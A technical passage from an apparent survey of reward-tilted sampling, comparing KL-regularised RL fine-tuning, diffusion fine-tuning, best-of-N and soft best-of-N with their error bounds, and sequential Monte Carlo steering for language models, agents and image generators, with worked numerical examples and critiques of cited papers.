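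They also cite evidence that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training reasoning models, may unintentionally estimate this forward penalty. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. If its penalty is forward, GRPO and soft best-of-N would not produce the same distribution at the same β, even in the limit.

### Fine-tuning diffusion models

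Weighted maximum likelihood has a direct counterpart for images. The developer adds noise to clean images, as in ordinary training, and minimises the squared error of each noise prediction multiplied by exp(r/β). The network then learns the score of the tilted distribution at every noise level. Jiao and colleagues write "maximize" in their formula for this, which must be a slip, since maximising the error would favour ever worse predictions. The uneven weights remain a problem.

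Most other methods start from the fact that the tilted score exactly equals the reference score plus the gradient of the soft value divided by β. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many reward-based methods for fine-tuning diffusion models, including several derived from reinforcement learning, amount to training the network's score to match an estimate of this sum. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the gradient.

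One approach computes the gradient of the reward of the network's current prediction of the clean image. This gradient has little random error but is systematically wrong at high noise levels, because the prediction is an average over many possible images. If a noisy picture could still become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the average is a blur of both, and a reward model may give the blur a low score even if it would score either cat highly.

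The other approach finishes the image, scores it, and relates the score to the random noise added along the way. It needs no gradient of the reward. Lee and colleagues prove that its estimate is right on average, but individual estimates vary widely. Their proof averages over images from the target process, which the model reaches only if training succeeds. Some methods add a small network to correct the error of the first approach, but they found that these corrections were negligible in practice. A simplified design based on this analysis trained five times as fast as an earlier method on a test of how well images match their prompts.

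Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, avoid reward gradients in another way. They work with flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and learn a velocity, the direction and speed at which to move a noisy sample. For a slight tilt, the velocity changes by about 1/β times its covariance with the reward. Suppose a noisy sample is equally likely to move left, at velocity −1, or right, at velocity +1, and earns a reward of 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left. The average velocity is 0 and the covariance is 0.5. A tilt with 1/β = 0.1 therefore changes the average velocity to about 0.05, which is very close to the exact value.

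At 1/β = 4, the same rule would give a velocity of 2, but the correct value is 0.96 and nothing in the example moves faster than 1. The exact update includes higher-order terms as well as the covariance. Potaptchik and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on a physics sampling problem and competitive results for fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Methods that penalise drift over the whole denoising path can miss the target distribution for a different reason. The starting noise comes from a fixed Gaussian distribution, and training changes only the steps that follow. Training can therefore make good images more likely from a given starting point, but it cannot change how often better starting points are drawn.

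The three-output example shows the size of the error if the first token, u or v, is treated as the starting noise. Fixing the probability of u at 0.80 and applying the correct rule afterwards gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.301, 0.200 and 0.499. B keeps its reference probability of 0.200 instead of falling to 0.153, because v leads only to B. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, who introduced a fine-tuning method called adjoint matching in 2024, identified this bias and removed it by adding enough fresh noise along the path during fine-tuning that the finished image no longer depends on where it started. All starting points then have the same soft value, so there is no need to favor some over others.

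### One network for every prompt

So far the prompt has been fixed, but the same network has to answer every prompt. RLHF maximises the average of J over prompts. If the network cannot match every target, training will therefore make the match worse on some prompts to make it better on others, and an update made for one prompt can change the answers to another. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately, so it has no such interaction.

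A single β also has very different effects on different prompts. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that raising accuracy to 90% takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. He compares different base models, but the same arithmetic applies to different prompts. At β ≈ 0.23, the odds rise by a factor of 81, which raises accuracy from 50% to 98.8% on one prompt but from 0.1% to only 7.5% on another. Even a model trained to match the tilted distribution exactly would therefore fail most attempts at the hardest problems.

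### Training without a KL term

Many developers have stopped using the penalty. Dymetman cites Liu and colleagues (2025) and Yu and colleagues (2025), who advocate dropping it as unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. The GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes that Lambert describes leave it out too.

Training without a penalty on moving away from the reference distribution can still reach a tilted distribution if it stops at the right time. If each step maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength 1/η, on moving away from the current model, it multiplies every probability by exp(η · r(x)) and rescales. After K steps, the model is the reference distribution tilted by exp(Kη · r(x)), so β equals 1/(Kη). In the three-output example, 40 steps with η = 0.1 give exactly the distribution for β = 0.25. If training continues, β keeps falling and the model does not settle at that distribution.

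Real updates are noisier than these ideal steps, and noise alone can reduce variety. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study a model that repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on them, with the same reward for every answer. Because the rewards are equal, the probabilities don't change on average. Suppose two answers start at 50% each and one noisy step moves them to 60% and 40%, with either answer equally likely to gain. The average for each answer is still 50%, but entropy, a measure of variety, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. Since the next step starts from the new probabilities, the losses accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at each step under a condition on how entropy varies along the update. They found that entropy also fell on average when every answer had a reward of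 −1, even though that might seem to favour rare answers.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent results from a one-layer model trained to find routes through a network of 100 points. Correct routes received a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Without a KL term, the variety of the model's routes kept shrinking even after it reached perfect accuracy on its training problems. By then every sampled route was correct and received the same reward, so the model was training on its own output, as in Huang and colleagues' analysis. Adding a KL term preserved variety, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Huang and colleagues propose a compromise that penalises drift only among the correct answers, which leaves the model free to move away from wrong ones.

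### Why trained models lose variety

Researchers agree that reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, but they disagree about the cause. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target itself, which has little variety when β is small. This is compatible with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty keeps every output possible. Suppose that the reference model gives ten good answers equally often, with rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and so on down to 0.91. The tilted probabilities are:

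| β | Best answer | Second-best | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.136 | 0.061 |
| 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.233 | 0.00008 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

All ten answers remain possible in every row, but in the last row a user would see the best answer 99.995% of the time, even though the tenth is almost as good.

Other researchers blame the reverse KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) connects the loss of variety to this standard divergence, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that it makes a model settle on the first good solution it finds. They add a term to GRPO that compares the model's relative probabilities for a group of sampled answers with weights proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%.

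The improvement does not show that the choice of divergence caused the collapse. The paper's derivation treats standard training as the limit in which the temperature goes to zero. In that limit the target is a single best answer, so minimising the forward divergence would collapse the model too. The new term also leaves out the reference model, so it changes the target as well as the divergence.

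Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to maximising average reward. Ordinary gradient training pushes each answer by its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. It therefore pushes the more common of two equally good answers harder, which widens that answer's lead.

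The effect can be large. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, a second correct answer 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. Following their equation until errors fall to 0.1% raises the ratio of the first correct answer to the second from 2:1 to about 10:1. The tilted distribution would keep it at 2:1 for any β.

This collapse depends on how the optimisation algorithm takes its steps, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling it inevitable whatever the algorithm. Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update, which maximises reward while staying close to the current model, multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor and so preserves their ratio. The equation also does not describe training with a KL penalty, whose optimum is the tilted distribution. Sinha and colleagues' remedy, dividing each reward by the answer's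 current probability, reduced collapse in their tests, but it too changes the target. Without a KL penalty, it makes probabilities proportional to rewards, which in the three-output example gives A 1.6%, B 16.4% and C 82%, however common each was in the reference model.

Training can fail to reach the target distribution even when the network can represent it. Dymetman repeated the three-token experiment with a model that could remember the first token. At small β the model still collapsed, because the steep early gain from validity led it to concentrate on a few sequences.

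When a language model's answers lack variety, developers can check whether the target distribution or the training is responsible by sampling a range of answers to one prompt and plotting log [π(x)/π_ref(x)] against the reward. If the model has reached a tilted distribution, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β, and any lack of variety comes from the target. Equally rewarded answers at very different heights on the plot suggest that training has favoured some for reasons unrelated to reward. The check also works for models trained without a KL term. If their points form a line, its slope gives the temperature that training has reached.

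## Best-of-N sampling and its soft version

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N independent draws from the reference model. The soft version instead picks draw x_i at random with probability

exp(r(x_i)/β) / [exp(r(x_1)/β) + … + exp(r(x_N)/β)]

If four draws from the three-output model are A, A, B and C, plain best-of-4 returns C. At β = 0.25, the soft version gives the four draws weights of 1.07, 1.07, 1.93 and 26.58, so it returns C 87% of the time, A 7% and B 6%. The soft version approaches plain best-of-4 as β falls toward zero, and approaches a random pick among the draws as β grows, which is the same as drawing once from the reference model.

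Neither version needs gradients, the normalising constant Z or the model's own probabilities, so both work with a model available only through an API. Each answer requires generating and scoring N samples.

The soft version is an older statistical procedure called sampling importance resampling, which draws samples from one distribution and resamples them by weight to approximate another. *BR-SNIS* (2022), a paper on this family of methods, notes that dividing by the total weight of the sample introduces a bias. In soft best-of-N, that bias is the difference between the distribution of returned outputs and the target distribution at finite N.

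### Why the soft version approaches the target

Let P_N(x) be the probability that soft best-of-N returns x. The N draws are interchangeable, so it is enough to work out how often the first draw is x and gets picked, then multiply by N. This gives

P_N(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · E[1/Z_N]

where Z_N is the average of N weights, one belonging to x and the others to N − 1 independent draws. As N grows, the single weight of x stops mattering, and the law of large numbers brings Z_N to Z. P_N(x) therefore approaches π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, which is the tilted distribution.

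Jiao and colleagues prove this for rewards between zero and some maximum. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) requires only a finite Z, so the limit does not depend on a cap on rewards, although the cap affects how fast the method converges.

Phan and colleagues also prove that, at every N, soft best-of-N has a KL divergence from the reference model no larger than the target's. Using too few samples therefore leaves it too close to the reference model. In the three-output example at β = 0.25, soft best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.10, against 0.93 for the target.

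A developer can check this drift using only the selection probabilities, by computing log N minus their entropy for each batch of N draws and averaging over batches. Phan and colleagues show that the expected value of this quantity is at least the true drift and exceeds the target's divergence by at most log 2, or about 0.69. An earlier bound, which used only N and the range of rewards, would approach 3.28 in the three-output example as N grows, more than three times the correct value.

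### How many samples it takes

Jiao and colleagues bound the relative error in each output's probability by a multiple of exp(r_max/β) · √(log N / N), where r_max is the highest possible reward. This bound is small only if N exceeds roughly exp(2·r_max/β) · log N. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential alone is about 485 million.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a much better bound. Write w(x) for π*(x)/π_ref(x), the factor by which the target raises or lowers the probability of x, and v for the variance of w under the reference model. Then

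KL(π* ‖ P_N) ≤ log(1 + v/N)

which is about v/N once N is much larger than v. The proof replaces the average of 1/Z_N by 1 over the average of Z_N, which can only make P_N(x) look smaller. For rewards between 0 and 1, v is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), or roughly exp(1/β)/4 when β is small. At β = 0.1 this is about 5,500, so 550,000 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.01. The requirement is still exponential in 1/β, but the exponent is half as large.

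In the three-output example at β = 0.25, v is 4.84. The table compares the soft version with this bound, and its last column gives the divergence for plain best-of-N.

| N | A | B | C | KL(π* ‖ soft) | Upper bound | KL(π* ‖ plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.933 | 1.765 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.672 | 0.234 | 0.093 | 0.614 | 1.230 | 0.590 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.243 | 0.164 | 0.351 | 0.793 | 0.375 |
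| 16 | 0.434 | 0.202 | 0.364 | 0.056 | 0.264 | 0.911 |
| 64 | 0.347 | 0.166 | 0.487 | 0.0035 | 0.073 | 5.39 |
| Target | 0.318 | 0.153 | 0.529 | 0 | | |

The probability of B rises and then falls as the batch size grows. Most small batches contain no C, so B is usually selected when it appears. Once batches are large enough to contain C, C takes probability from both A and B.

The same paper claims a matching lower bound, which would mean that the divergence cannot fall faster than 1/N. This is a mistake. In the table, going from 16 to 64 samples cuts the divergence by a factor of 16, which is what a rate of 1/N² would give. The paper's own two-output example shows the same thing. With both outputs equally likely and exp(1/β) = 3, exact calculation gives divergences of 0.035, 0.0077 and 0.0017 at N = 2, 4 and 8. The published derivation drops a term of order 1/N that cancels the one it keeps.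 With both terms,

P_N(x) ≈ π*(x) · [1 + (1 + v − w(x))/N]

for large N. Each probability is therefore off by an amount of order 1/N, and the divergence is about the variance of w under the target, divided by 2N². The outputs that the target raises most are the ones that soft best-of-N still returns too rarely.

This faster rate applies only when N is well above v, which can be very large. For the bell-curve rewards discussed under weighted maximum likelihood, v is about nine million at β = 0.25. But a small β does not always make v large. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the reference model is right 1% of the time, the target cannot raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of 100, so v is at most 99 for every β. In this case, 10,000 samples are enough to bring the divergence below 0.01 at β = 0.001, whereas the general formula gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The exponential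 in r_max/β describes only the worst case, and the number of samples needed depends on how rarely the reference model produces the outputs that carry most of the target's probability.

A better rule for choosing among the draws would not remove that worst case. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, studied every possible rule for picking one of N draws. They measured error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If we know only that the target's KL divergence from the reference distribution is D, reducing the error to ε can require a number of samples exponential in D/ε.

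When the highest possible reward is known, rejection sampling is better than soft best-of-N. It accepts each draw with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), the "yes" probability of the invented event described earlier, so accepted draws follow π* exactly. In the three-output example, it needs about 11 draws on average and has a 0.2% chance of accepting none of 64, while soft best-of-64 still returns C about 4 percentage points too rarely. But a learned reward model usually has no known maximum, so the developer has to guess one. If the guess is too low, the accepted outputs no longer follow the target, and if it is far too high, most of the draws are wasted. Soft best-of-N needs no such guess and always returns an output.

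### Plain best-of-N uses only the ranking

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of plain best-of-N when no two outputs have the same reward. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns x when all N draws score at most r(x) but not all of them score lower, which has probability

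F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N

In the three-output example, plain best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.75⁴ = 0.32, B with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.75⁴ = 0.50, and C with probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19. The target probabilities at β = 0.25 are 0.32, 0.15 and 0.53 for A, B and C. The match on A is a coincidence. Best-of-4 returns B more often than C, even though C earns five times as much reward as B.

The formula depends only on the order of the rewards. If B's reward fell from 0.164 to 0.017, just above A's, best-of-4 would still return B half the time, while the target would cut B's probability from 15% to 9%. A developer therefore need not choose a temperature or worry about the scale of the reward, since any rescaling that preserves the order gives the same results. But because only the order matters, no value of N reproduces the target in this example. At N = 15, plain best-of-N returns C 54% of the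 time, which is close to the target, but it returns B 45% of the time and almost never returns A. Drawing more samples moves it further from the target, as the last column of the table shows, because plain best-of-N approaches a distribution that always returns C.

Best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.239 and a KL divergence of 0.42 from the reference model. A tilted distribution with the same divergence (β ≈ 0.336) has an average reward of 0.318. Because best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the rewards, its average reward is about a quarter below what is available at that divergence.

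Researchers long calculated the drift of best-of-N with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for N = 4. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. The formula comes from replacing each output's reward with its percentile among the reference model's outputs, a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N such numbers has density N·u^(N−1), and the KL divergence of that density from the even spread is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. This calculation treats every percentile as a separate output. When one output covers a range of percentiles, as A covers everything from 0 to 0.75, merging them removes some of the difference between the two distributions and lowers the divergence.

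The gap can grow without limit. If the model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-N can at best always return the better one, which gives a divergence of log 2, but the formula exceeds 3 by N = 60. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is off by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts, where any exact wording is very improbable, and poor for one-word answers.

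The bound also limits how far best-of-N can move a model, whereas training has no such limit. At N = 1,000 the divergence is at most 5.9, and each further tenfold increase in computation adds only about 2.3.

### When plain best-of-N does match a tilt

In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Best-of-N then makes correct answers more common and, with ties broken at random, keeps the reference model's proportions among them. The tilted distribution does the same, so every best-of-N distribution equals a tilt at some β. That β depends on the prompt. With N = 16, it is 0.36 if the reference model is right 0.1% of the time, 0.27 at 10%, and 0.09 at 50%. RLHF uses one β for all prompts, so even a perfectly trained model would distribute its improvements across prompts differently from best-of-16, which tilts more strongly on easy questions.

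When no two draws ever tie, an exact match requires a very particular spread of rewards. Best-of-N multiplies the density of an output by N·F(x)^(N−1), and the tilt multiplies it by exp(r(x)/β)/Z. The two factors are equal for every output only if F is itself an exponential function of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this happens exactly when the probability that a draw's reward is at most l has the form

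exp[(l − b) / (β(N − 1))] for l up to a cap b

Under this law, most outputs score close to the cap, with fewer and fewer at lower scores. The average shortfall from the cap is β(N − 1). If the average shortfall is 0.5, best-of-6 is identical to a tilt at β = 0.1. Nothing suggests that real reward models produce such a distribution.

Plain best-of-N can raise the average reward nearly as much as the tilt does, even though it samples from a different distribution. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and outputs never tie, best-of-4 raises the average reward by 1.03, while a tilt with the same KL divergence from the reference model raises it by 1.13. For best-of-100 the figures are 2.51 and 2.69. This may be why experimenters have often found best-of-N competitive with RLHF. But the KL divergence of best-of-N from the matching tilt grows with N, from 0.11 at N = 4 to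 0.49 at N = 100.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved a more general match between best-of-N and the tilted distribution for long sequences. They assumed that an output's m tokens are independent draws from one distribution and that its reward is the sum of the tokens' rewards. They let N grow as exp(mδ), where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token. When m is large, the average reward per token varies little from draw to draw, and the best of exp(mδ) draws has an average very close to a predictable level. The tilted distribution with a KL divergence of mδ concentrates at the same level.

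The paper's theorem proves only that the divergence between the two methods, divided by the sequence length m, goes to zero. A divergence of 0.01 per token still adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, so the paper's informal statement that the two distributions become vanishingly close is stronger than its theorem. The required number of samples also becomes impractically large for long sequences. At δ = 0.11, the value in the paper's illustration, a 10-token sequence needs about 3 samples and a 1,000-token sequence needs about 6 × 10⁴⁷.

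Yang and colleagues also compared the methods on randomly generated examples with a single output. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000, and with fewer than 10 it stayed below 0.5. But random rewards have no particular relation to the reference model's probabilities, whereas in the three-output example the best output is also the rarest.

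Real tokens depend on earlier ones. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to Markov sequences, in which each state depends only on the previous one. A state may contain several tokens, so a language model with a fixed context window formally qualifies. The reward must still be a sum of local pieces, which is a harder assumption to accept. It is reasonable for a penalty on repeated words, but not for a reward for a correct proof, where a single bad step can make the rest worthless.

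### Why long outputs need so many samples

The same concentration that produces the match also makes selecting among whole sequences inefficient. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* works this out for sequences of m independent tokens, where each token's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the sequence's reward is their average. The chance that a sequence's reward exceeds the mean by at least ε is at most exp(−2mε²), so getting one such sequence on average takes at least exp(2mε²) draws. For a gain of 0.1, this minimum is about 7 draws at 100 tokens and 485 million at 1,000.

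Choosing token by token takes far less compute in this setting. If half of all tokens have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, drawing each token twice and keeping the better one raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75. This requires two draws per token, regardless of sequence length.

Soft best-of-N has the same difficulty. Let ρ be 1 plus the variance of w for a single token. Because the tokens are independent, the variance for the whole sequence is ρ^m − 1, and the bound on the divergence becomes

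log(1 + (ρ^m − 1)/N)

With ρ = 1.05, a very mild tilt of each token, ρ^m is about 130 at 100 tokens and 1.5 × 10²¹ at 1,000. The paper prints (ρ − 1)^m instead of ρ^m − 1. This must be an error, because for small ρ the printed formula would make long sequences easier than short ones, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

The argument does not depend on additive rewards. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, only 1.2% of complete solutions are correct. Sampling whole solutions until one is correct therefore takes about 87 attempts on average, or more than 1,700 steps. With a reliable check after every step, the model could redo each failed step immediately and finish in about 25 steps.

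Blockwise selection is an intermediate option. It draws several continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an N about ten times smaller. However, it requires scoring unfinished outputs. The correct scores would be the soft values, and the next section describes methods that estimate them and resample during generation.

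### Other ways of spending computation on an answer

A method samples from the tilted distribution only if it reweights draws from a fixed model by a fixed reward. Drawing answers until a checker accepts one meets this condition, because it samples from the reference model conditioned on a correct answer. Soft best-of-N also meets it with any learned reward, and plain best-of-N meets it with a checker if β is allowed to vary by prompt.

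Majority voting doesn't sample from a tilted distribution of this kind, because whether an answer wins depends on how often the other answers turn up. Suppose three final answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three votes, with ties broken at random, return them with probabilities 0.560, 0.276 and 0.164. With many votes, the most probable answer wins almost every time. Using the log-probability of the final answer as the reward doesn't reproduce this behavior, even if β shrinks as the votes increase, because no single β fits the three-vote figures. The first two answers require a β of about 2.6 and the last two about 3.5.

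Majority voting and best-of-N differ more in practice than this mismatch suggests. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 30%, taking more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Best-of-16 with a reliable checker finds the correct answer 99.7% of the time. Voting is useful mainly because it needs no checker.

A variant of voting comes closer to sampling from the tilted distribution. It sums exp(r/β) over the draws that reach each final answer, instead of counting them, so each total is proportional to an estimate of that answer's probability under the tilted distribution. It then returns the answer with the highest estimated probability rather than a random sample.

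Methods that make a model reason for longer fit the reward-tilted distribution less well. Budget forcing appends "Wait" to a chain of reasoning, which differs from conditioning the model on having written that word, because conditioning would also favour the chains after which the model was likely to write it. If two chains are equally common, but the model would continue with "Wait" 10% of the time after the first and 1% after the second, conditioning makes the first ten times as common as the second, while forcing the word leaves them equally common. The forced text can also be something the reference model would almost never produce. Asking a model to revise its previous answer breaks the assumption that attempts are independent samples from the same distribution, since each attempt depends on the last.

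Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to think at length use extra computation in another way. Their long chain of thought is a single draw (N = 1) from a distribution that training has already changed, so any tilt happened during training.

Tilting by training and tilting by selection can be combined. If training reaches the tilted distribution at temperature β₁, and soft best-of-N then selects among the trained model's outputs at β₂ using the same reward, the exponents add. The limit is the original reference model tilted at a temperature β given by 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. In the three-output example, training at β₁ = 0.5 and selecting at β₂ = 0.5 gives the same target as before, β = 0.25. But the variance v that sets the number of samples falls from 4.84 to 0.70, so selection needs about a seventh as many draws for the same guarantee.

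## Step-by-step search guided by value estimates

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on finished outputs that it then discards. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this waste by growing N partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and periodically copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Identifying the promising ones requires the soft value of each partial output. This value can rarely be computed exactly, so the algorithm uses an estimate, V̂.

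### Propose, weight, resample

In each round the program extends every particle by one step, which it draws from a proposal distribution q. If s is the partial output before the step and s′ the partial output after it, the program multiplies the particle's weight by

[π_ref(s′ | s) / q(s′ | s)] · exp( (V̂(s′) − V̂(s)) / β )

It then draws N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, and resets every weight to 1. High-weight particles usually appear several times in the new set, and low-weight ones tend to disappear.

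The first factor in the weight corrects for proposals that differ from the reference model, and it equals 1 if the reference model makes the proposals. The second factor is large when a step raises the estimated value. For a finished output, V̂ is the reward, so multiplying the weights along a whole output cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves [π_ref(x) / q(x)] · exp(r(x)/β), times a constant that is the same for every particle. This is the correction that turns samples from q into samples from π*. Resampling preserves this correction because the expected number of copies of a particle is proportional to its weight. As N grows, the distribution of the final particles approaches π*, however poor the estimates are.

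In the three-output example, A and C begin with the token u, and B begins with v. Suppose that at β = 0.25 the program uses the average reward in place of the soft value. The average is 0.066 after u and 0.164 after v, so the first resampling puts 27% of a large population on v, compared with 15% under π*. At the second step, the weights are 0.82 for A, 1.00 for B and 20.4 for C. These weights bring the probabilities to 0.318, 0.153 and 0.529, which match π*.

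The bad estimate still does harm when there are few particles. With 16 particles, the chance that none reaches C is 47%, compared with 42% for the exact soft values. The chance is 44% if the program does not resample after the first token, so resampling with the bad estimate is worse here than waiting for the reward. Waiting for the reward is soft best-of-N, the special case in which the reference model proposes every step, V̂ stays constant until the end, and the program resamples once, among finished outputs.

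If the proposals come from the reference model, the weights are unequal even when the soft values are exact. In the example, the last step gives C a weight of 10 and A a weight of 0.4. But if q is the exact step rule, which multiplies π_ref(s′ | s) by exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β), the two factors in the weight cancel. Every particle then has weight 1 at every step, and a single particle is an exact sample. Statisticians call this version, which uses the value estimates in both the proposals and the weights, twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

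Resampling along the way helps most with long outputs. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution with an 80% success rate per step, 16 complete attempts include a correct one only 17% of the time. With a reliable check after each step, 16 particles almost always yield a correct solution for the same amount of generation, because each round needs only one particle to have taken a correct step. But resampling reduces variety. About four in five pairs of finished solutions descend from the same first step, so the 16 particles are equivalent to far fewer than 16 independent samples.

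### Language models and agents

Estimates good enough to shape the proposals are hard to learn, because a sampler that rarely reaches high-reward outputs provides few examples to learn from. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) approach the target gradually. They run the current sampler and reweight its finished outputs toward π* as far as a limit on the KL divergence allows. They then fit the estimates to the reweighted outputs by maximum likelihood, and repeat. They report better scores on their main objectives than other inference-time methods with the same sampling budget, for both text diffusion models and image generators.

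Shaping an ordinary language model's proposals requires the probability of every possible next token, which the providers of closed models generally do not reveal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its proposals directly from the closed model and uses value estimates only in the weights. It applies this method to agents, which are language models that take a series of actions in an environment. Each particle is the history of one attempt at a task.

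The estimates come from a second, smaller model (3 to 11 billion parameters) that Hwang and colleagues trained on the agent's attempts. They ran 15 particles and resampled only at steps chosen by cross-validation. The three environments were WebShop, an online shop; SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments; and TextCraft, a crafting game. The table gives the average score of the highest-reward attempt.

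| Environment | Agent | One attempt | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

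Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best, except for the weakest agent on TextCraft. Resampling usually raises the score further, but it lowered the score for GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this agent's short, confident attempts gave the value model too little variety to learn from, so the program sometimes dropped good attempts. When they replaced the trained value model with a prompt asking a language model to rate each state, the results were on average no better than best-of-15.

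These scores measure how well the method finds a good attempt. They are weak evidence that it samples from π*, since Hwang and colleagues always return the attempt with the highest reward. They also trained the value model to predict the average future reward instead of the soft value, because they had only one attempt, and so one reward, from each state. In their tests, this simpler target performed well compared with the soft value, which takes more computation to estimate.

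Hwang and colleagues also compared search with training. On SciWorld, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters needed 25 particles to beat published scores for the same model after GRPO training. With GPT-5.1 as the agent and a value model based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, five particles were enough to beat that Qwen model trained with GRPO. The second result is stronger evidence about GPT-5.1 than about search, since the agents differ. In both cases the program picked the best attempt using the environment's reward, which a real shopping agent would not have.

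A cheaper agent with search can also compete with a more expensive one. On WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini with Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.488 at a cost of $0.14, while GPT-5.1 with best-of-15 scored 0.519 at a cost of $0.39. On SciWorld, the cheaper agent scored 0.673 against 0.533, at a third of the cost, but GPT-4.1-mini was already ahead of GPT-5.1 there when each had one attempt. Hwang and colleagues also switched off the OpenAI models' built-in reasoning.

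### Feynman-Kac steering of image models

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) applies the same algorithm to diffusion models under the name Feynman-Kac steering. The particles are noisy images, and each step removes some noise. The weights can follow the formula above, but any set of factors whose product along the path is exp(r/β) has the same limit. For images, Singhal and colleagues had most success with factors based on the highest estimate a particle had reached so far, plus a final factor that brings the product back to exp(r/β).

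The experiment used four particles and 100 denoising steps, with resampling about every 20 steps. The reward was ImageReward, a model of human preferences with scores between about −2 and 2. β was 0.1, which is low enough that resampling comes close to keeping only the best particle. The proposals came from models using CFG with a weight of 7.5, so the reference distribution is the one those guided models produce.

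The table gives scores on GenEval, a test of whether images show what the prompt asked for. The fine-tuned versions use DPO.

| Model | One image | Fine-tuned, one image | Best-of-4 | Steered, best of 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | – | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Singhal and colleagues emphasise that Stable Diffusion 2.1 with steering, at 0.8 billion parameters, beats the fine-tuned SDXL, at 2.6 billion, by 0.629 to 0.581, and takes 9.1 seconds rather than 11.5. This is useful for anyone with a small model and a good reward, but steering adds little beyond best-of-4, which alone brings the smaller model to 0.617, or 90% of the improvement. For the other two models, best-of-4 accounts for 77% and 85% of the improvement. The fine-tuned models were also trained on other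 preference data, so the comparison changes the reward as well as the method.

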